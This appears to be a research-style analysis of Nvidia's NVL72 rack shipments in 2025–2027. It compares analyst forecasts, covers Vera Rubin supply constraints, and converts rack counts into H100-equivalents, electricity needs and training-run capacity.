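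Nvidia's revenue gives a rough upper limit on rack shipments. In Morgan Stanley's cost breakdown, a GB300 rack contains about $3.0 million of GPUs, CPUs and networking chips, nearly all Nvidia's. Three months at April's rate would therefore bring Nvidia about $75 billion. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Vera Rubin accounted for nearly $20 billion of that, which leaves about $88 billion for GB300 racks, HGX servers and the network equipment that connects racks. Blackwell racks could still have been shipping at April's rate in the autumn, but not much faster. Nomura's lower number also fits within the limit.

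### Rack prices and a check from TrendForce

Dividing the value of NVL72 output, which TrendForce publishes, by the price of a rack gives a separate estimate for 2026. Fudzilla (2025) reported that Morgan Stanley put the price of a GB200 rack at about $3.1 million. The bank's later estimates are $4.0 million for a GB300 and $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack bought from an ODM. Brands such as Dell and Lenovo charge more. Memory and GPUs explain about four-fifths of the increase from GB300 to Vera Rubin. The cost of memory rises from $374,000 to $2.0 million per rack, because each rack holds more of it and memory has become much more expensive. The cost of the GPUs rises from $2.5 million to $4.0 million. If customers bought some of the memory themselves, the price of a Vera Rubin rack would fall to about $6.7 million.

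TrendForce forecast in August 2026 that NVL72 output would be worth more than $710 billion in 2027, up 214% from 2026. That implies about $226 billion for 2026, or about 57,000 racks if every rack were a GB300 at $4 million.

Vera Rubin racks cost more, so including them lowers the estimate. With KGI's 5,000 to 10,000 Vera Rubin racks included, $226 billion would buy only 47,000 to 52,000 racks of both kinds. However, TrendForce's sum excludes the GB200, so any GB200 racks shipped early in 2026 would add to the estimate. The result also depends heavily on the price per rack, which comes from Morgan Stanley rather than TrendForce. At $3.5 million a rack, the all-GB300 figure would be 65,000. This calculation supports the lower forecasts for 2026 but is too rough to rule out KGI's.

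### What held back Vera Rubin

In June 2026, suppliers dismissed doubts about Vera Rubin and expected business to pick up from the third quarter (Lee, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*, 2026). The ramp began largely as they expected. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which Nvidia's management called the fastest ramp in the company's history, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also describes it as a record debut.

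According to Morgan Stanley's breakdown, each Vera Rubin rack contains $4.9 million of chips that Nvidia would normally supply, or about $6 million including memory that Nvidia may resell. At those values, $20 billion of revenue would cover 3,300 to 4,100 racks if it all came from NVL72s. The finished racks would appear some weeks later, so this fits KGI's forecast of 5,000 to 10,000 racks in the fourth quarter.

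Supply was nonetheless short. DigiTimes was reporting constraints on Vera Rubin by 9 November (Lee and Li, *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*, 2026). Later that month Nomura cut its 2026 forecast for Rubin chips by 19%, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) lists three causes:

- **HBM4 yields.** Rubin GPUs use HBM4, a new generation of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack several thin memory chips on top of each other, and one bad layer or connection can ruin the whole stack. A GPU without its memory is useless, so low yields limit the number of GPUs directly.
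- **Packaging.** TSMC's advanced packaging lines are short of capacity again, as they were in 2024.
- **Cooling.** A Rubin GPU can draw up to 2,300 watts, against 1,200 in the GB200, by Morgan Stanley's figures. The new rack has no fans, so liquid has to carry away the heat from every part of it. That takes more metal plates and more couplings that can leak.

The first two reduce the supply of chips, while the third can delay a rack even when all its chips are ready. Nomura did not say how much each contributed.

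Nomura cut its forecast by 390,000 Rubin chips but only 2,000 racks. That many chips would fill about 5,400 racks if each is a full GPU. Some of the chips were probably going into other servers, and many of those due in December would not have been in a finished rack by the end of the year anyway.

### Forecasts for 2027

Nomura raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 racks to 75,000. About 2,000 of the 9,000 added racks were delayed from 2026, so delays explain little of the increase, although EconoTimes presents the revisions as mainly a matter of timing. Nomura links the other 7,000 to SpaceX's plan to expand its computing capacity from about 3 gigawatts to more than 13 during 2027.

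Nomura seems to doubt that plan. If each Vera Rubin rack needs 200 kilowatts, a round number somewhat above the 166 that its GPUs alone can draw, ten gigawatts would power 50,000 racks. But Nomura expects SpaceX and all the smaller cloud companies together to buy 55–60% of Nvidia's racks in 2027, or at most 45,000.

TrendForce expects shipments of NVL72 racks to grow by more than 50% in 2027, whereas Nomura's forecasts imply 25%. Both could still be forecasting about the same number of racks, since 50% growth from 50,000 would give Nomura's 75,000. But TrendForce's figure of $710 billion for 2027 suggests a higher number. It would buy 91,000 Vera Rubin racks at Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million each, and more racks if some were cheaper GB300s, for which TrendForce expects strong demand through the first half of the year. For the total to be only 75,000, the average rack would have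 to cost about $9.5 million. That is possible, because TrendForce warns that wafers and memory may become more expensive, but it is well above Morgan Stanley's estimate.

KGI's forecast of 60,000 to 70,000 racks for 2027 covers only Vera Rubin. Adding 10,000 GB300 racks would bring it to 70,000 to 80,000, which is close to Nomura's total but well below the number implied by TrendForce's dollar figure at current prices.

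## What the rack volumes imply for the growth of AI computing power

The NVL72 racks shipped in 2025 have about as much computing power as 5 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Forecasts for 2026 imply the equivalent of another 11 to 15 million H100s. The 2025 racks made up a little over a third of the AI computing power sold worldwide that year, so growth in rack shipments is a useful but incomplete guide to growth in the total.

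### From racks to computing power and electricity

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100 at a stated precision (the number of bits a chip uses to store each number). According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB200 rack performs 360 petaflops (360 million billion operations per second) at 16 bits, and an H100 performs about 2 petaflops (1,979 teraflops).

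Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip certain zeros. Without it, the "dense" speed is half as high, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* explains. Most estimates of computing power use dense speeds, and dividing a sparse figure for one chip by a dense figure for another would double or halve the result. The conversion goes as follows:

1. Half of 360 petaflops is 180 petaflops per rack.
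2. Dividing by 72 gives 2.5 petaflops per GPU, which is also the dense speed that SemiAnalysis lists.
3. The H100's dense speed is about 0.99 petaflops, so each Blackwell GPU in a rack equals 2.53 H100s.
4. Multiplying by 72 gives about 182 H100-equivalents per rack.

Nvidia lists the same 16-bit speed for the GB200 and GB300, so the calculation works for both racks. The result is also the same at 8 bits, because Blackwell GPUs and the H100 both run twice as fast at that precision.

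The electricity estimates in the table below use 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack, the range between SemiAnalysis's and TrendForce's figures for the GB200. The table treats every rack as a Blackwell rack, although Nomura's total almost certainly includes some Vera Rubin racks.

| Rack total | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Power drawn by the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (KGI, 2025) | 1.8 million | 4.5 million | 3.0–3.5 gigawatts |
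| 29,000 (Morgan Stanley, 2025) | 2.1 million | 5.3 million | 3.5–4.1 gigawatts |
| 60,000 (Nomura, 2026) | 4.3 million | 10.9 million | 7.2–8.4 gigawatts |
| 80,000 (top of Morgan Stanley's range, 2026) | 5.8 million | 14.6 million | 9.6–11.2 gigawatts |

A data center also needs power for cooling, networking and other equipment. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips. At 1,400 watts per GPU, that is about 200 kilowatts for each GB300 rack, so 60,000 to 80,000 racks would need 12 to 16 gigawatts.

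H100-equivalents measure theoretical speed. Nvidia advertises the GB200 rack as four times as fast as the same number of H100s at training large models, and 30 times as fast at running them for users (inference). These figures are Nvidia's own projections for conditions it chose. But the rack is probably more than 2.5 times as fast as the same number of H100s on very large models, because its 72 GPUs can exchange data much faster than GPUs in separate servers.

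### How fast the total is growing

Growth rates are only reliable when the figures come from the same forecaster. KGI's totals rise from 25,000 racks to between 65,000 and 70,000, or 2.6 to 2.8 times. Morgan Stanley's rise from 29,000 to between 70,000 and 80,000, or 2.4 to 2.8 times. Mixing the lowest and highest figures from different forecasters would give anything from 2.1 to 3.2 times, and much of that spread would come from differences in what the forecasters count.

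For Blackwell racks alone, computing power at 16 bits grows exactly as fast as the number of racks. At 4 bits, a precision used mainly for inference, computing power grows faster because the GB300's dense speed is 1.5 times the GB200's.

Vera Rubin will widen the gap between growth in rack shipments and growth in computing power. If, for illustration, a Vera Rubin rack had twice the computing power of a GB300 rack, the 5,000 to 10,000 Vera Rubin racks that KGI forecasts for late 2026 would raise the year's computing power 7 to 15% above what the rack count implies. The 60,000 to 70,000 it forecasts for 2027 would match the computing power of 120,000 to 140,000 GB300 racks, even though the number of racks would barely have changed.

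Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google's TPU chips by its partner Broadcom rose about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while the chips' combined computing power doubled because the newer ones were faster.

A rack with more computing power does not necessarily provide more per dollar. At about twice the price of a GB300 rack, a Vera Rubin rack would need to be about twice as fast to provide the same computing power per dollar.

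### What the 2025 shortfall cost

Morgan Stanley's July 2024 forecast averaged 65,000 units for 2025, and the final counts averaged 27,000 racks. On paper, the difference of 38,000 racks would be 2.7 million GPUs, or 6.9 million H100-equivalents. That is more computing power than all the NVL72 racks shipped that year would provide.

The real loss was much smaller. If the 65,000 units were all half-racks, they held as many GPUs as 32,500 full racks, which cuts the difference to 5,500 full racks, or about 400,000 GPUs. Even those GPUs may not have been lost, because Nvidia could sell the chips in HGX servers or store them until racks were ready.

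Many of the Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by the end of October 2025 had evidently not gone out in NVL72 racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million of the GPUs outside China by then, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Morgan Stanley's count implies that no more than about 18,000 NVL72s had shipped by the same date, assuming that December's output was at least as high as November's. That many racks would hold about 1.3 million GPUs, less than half of Nvidia's total.

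The other 1.7 million GPUs can't all have gone into HGX servers, because Epoch AI considers the NVL72 by far the most common form of Blackwell. The racks that shipped in November and December needed about 800,000 GPUs, and Nvidia had probably sold most of those before the end of October. That leaves about 900,000 for HGX servers, other products and stock. Chip sales are therefore well ahead of rack shipments, so the two totals can differ widely at any date even if both are correct.

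Total GPU output is the better measure of the delay's effect. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 2.06 million Blackwell GPUs in the first nine months of 2025. Voronoi's graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's fourth-quarter shipments at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, the same unit Epoch AI uses. That is nearly 1.2 million GPUs if almost all were Blackwells, which would bring the total for the year to about 3.2 million.

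In May 2024, Morgan Stanley expected 1.5 to 2 million GB200 superchips in 2025, which contain 3 to 4 million GPUs. Output was near the bottom of that range, about 800,000 GPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, below the top. The comparison makes Nvidia's output look slightly better than it was, because the forecast covered only GB200s and the sales estimate covers every kind of Blackwell. However, actual output may have been higher than estimated, because Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwells through October, 15% below Huang's figure.

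The clearer shortfall came in late 2024. Morgan Stanley had expected 420,000 superchips, or 840,000 GPUs, in the second half of that year, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only about 200,000 Blackwell GPUs. Customers kept buying the previous generation. Nvidia sold about 680,000 H100s and H200s in the fourth quarter of 2024 and about 700,000 more by October 2025.

An HGX server is still not a full substitute for an NVL72, because it is less efficient for the largest models. A total in H100-equivalents does not capture that difference. Chips that waited months for a working rack also provided no computing power during that time.

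### Comparison with Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output from the company's revenue. It splits the revenue between generations of chips, then divides each generation's share by an estimated price per GPU, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200. This is a mostly independent check on the rack counts because it does not depend on Taiwanese ODMs' accounts or on conversations with suppliers. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

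By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That stock had tripled during the year, which implies about 13 million were new. NVL72 racks accounted for 4.5 to 5.3 million of these, or 34 to 40%. HGX servers, older Nvidia chips and rival chips made up the rest.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The rack forecasts for 2026 agree well with this, as they imply growth of 2.4 to 2.8 times. In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a faster rate of 3.3 times a year, but that trend started in 2022 and so included 2023, when sales of the new H100 drove growth of roughly six times. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024,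 but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Vera Rubin.

If annual additions rose from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to about 33 million in 2026, the cumulative total would reach 53 million, 2.6 to 2.7 times the total a year earlier. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6 times over a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times. The second figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed.

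### Racks of rival chips

Rack counts are a poor way to compare Nvidia with its rivals. KGI estimates that Amazon's racks of Trainium chips numbered 30,000 to 35,000 in 2025, more than its 25,000 for the NVL72, and will reach 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026. Yet in the fourth quarter of 2025, by Voronoi's figures, Amazon's chips added 221,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's added 13 times as many. A Trainium2 chip has about a quarter of the speed of a GB200's GPU, and racks also hold different numbers of chips. (KGI labels all of these racks Trainium3, but Epoch AI's data for 2025 list only Trainium2, so the earlier total probably includes the older chip.)

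Google is a larger rival to Nvidia than AMD or the Chinese company Huawei. Voronoi puts Google's TPUs at 976,000 H100-equivalents in that quarter, AMD's chips at 226,000 and Huawei's at 132,000. Nvidia's share was about 65%.

TPU shipments have since grown relative to Nvidia's. Somala and You estimated third-quarter shipments at about 800,000 TPUs, which equal 2 million H100s or 11,000 NVL72 racks in computing power. Morgan Stanley's April rate of 8,300 NVL72 racks a month would give about 25,000 in a quarter. KGI expects shipments of the newest TPU to exceed 70,000 racks, based on chip supply growth of 70 to 80% a year in 2026 and 2027. It expects shipments of AMD's first large liquid-cooled racks, called Helios, to reach only 6,000 to 10,000 in 2027.

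These figures are less certain than Nvidia's. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of all Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because of new information from Amazon, according to its *Changelog*. An error of that size greatly affects the estimate for Amazon, but it is less than 4% of the world's total AI computing power because each chip is slow.

### Who buys the racks

TrendForce estimates that the five largest North American cloud companies bought about 70% of Nvidia's rack-scale systems in 2025 and will buy 60% in 2026. Applied to KGI's totals, those shares imply that the five companies' purchases will rise from 17,500 racks to about 40,000, while all other buyers' purchases will rise from 7,500 to about 27,000.

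TrendForce attributes the shift mainly to CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and to Elon Musk's companies. In *SpaceX Awards Foxconn A Part In A Huge $52 Billion Order*, Saleem (July 2026) relayed a Taiwanese report that SpaceX had ordered about 13,000 GB300 racks. They would hold 936,000 GPUs, or 2.4 million H100-equivalents, and the order is half of KGI's 2025 total for all customers. Deliveries were due to run from the fourth quarter of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027, so only part of the order belongs in the 2026 total. It was unclear whether Foxconn would build all the racks.

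Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This estimate covers all AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's own designs. The increase does not contradict TrendForce's shares, which cover only new purchases of Nvidia's racks.

Companies that own AI computing power often rent it to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, and SpaceX rents some of its own to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest ran other systems, such as smaller companies' models and the software that recommends posts and ads on social media.

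### From delivery to operation

A delivered rack adds no computing power until it is running. CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it described the delay as weeks. Epoch AI's count starts earlier, because Nvidia may book revenue when it sells chips to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company has received them.

When the total stock of computing power is growing fast, even a short delay between sale and use leaves much of it not yet running. If the stock triples every year, the last three months' sales make up about a quarter of it. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two. Most of the uncertainty about working capacity therefore comes from the delay, and better rack counts would not remove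 that uncertainty.

CoreWeave's times apply to buildings that are ready. Where a building still lacks power, the delay depends on construction and the grid connection. Amazon's large campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. The racks forecast for 2026 would need 12 to 16 gigawatts, equal to the capacity of 11 to 15 such campuses. If builders can't provide that much in time, many racks could sit idle even if factories meet the forecasts, or customers could postpone deliveries and the forecasts would fall.

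### Total capacity and the size of training runs

Growth in rack shipments is only loosely connected to growth in the size of the largest AI models' training runs, because a single run needs a small fraction of the racks.

Take 1,000 racks running for 90 days. They contain 72,000 GPUs, each capable of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. In practice GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, and the run comes to

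72,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 5.6 × 10^26 operations.

That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run on its list, although developers have disclosed little about many newer models. But 1,000 racks are less than 2% of the shipments forecast for 2026, and at April's rate, the factories made that many in under four days.

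The 1,000 racks could complete a smaller run of 10^26 operations in 16 days, and fewer than 180 racks could complete it in 90 days.

AI companies need computing power for experiments and for serving users, as well as for final training runs. Total capacity limits how much of this work the industry can do. The size of a single run depends more on how many chips one developer can bring together, and that number is growing faster than chip sales. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with nine months for quarterly chip sales.

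AI developers' computing power can't grow faster than the world's total forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, their growth would depend almost entirely on how many new chips Nvidia and its rivals could deliver and how quickly data centers could switch them on.
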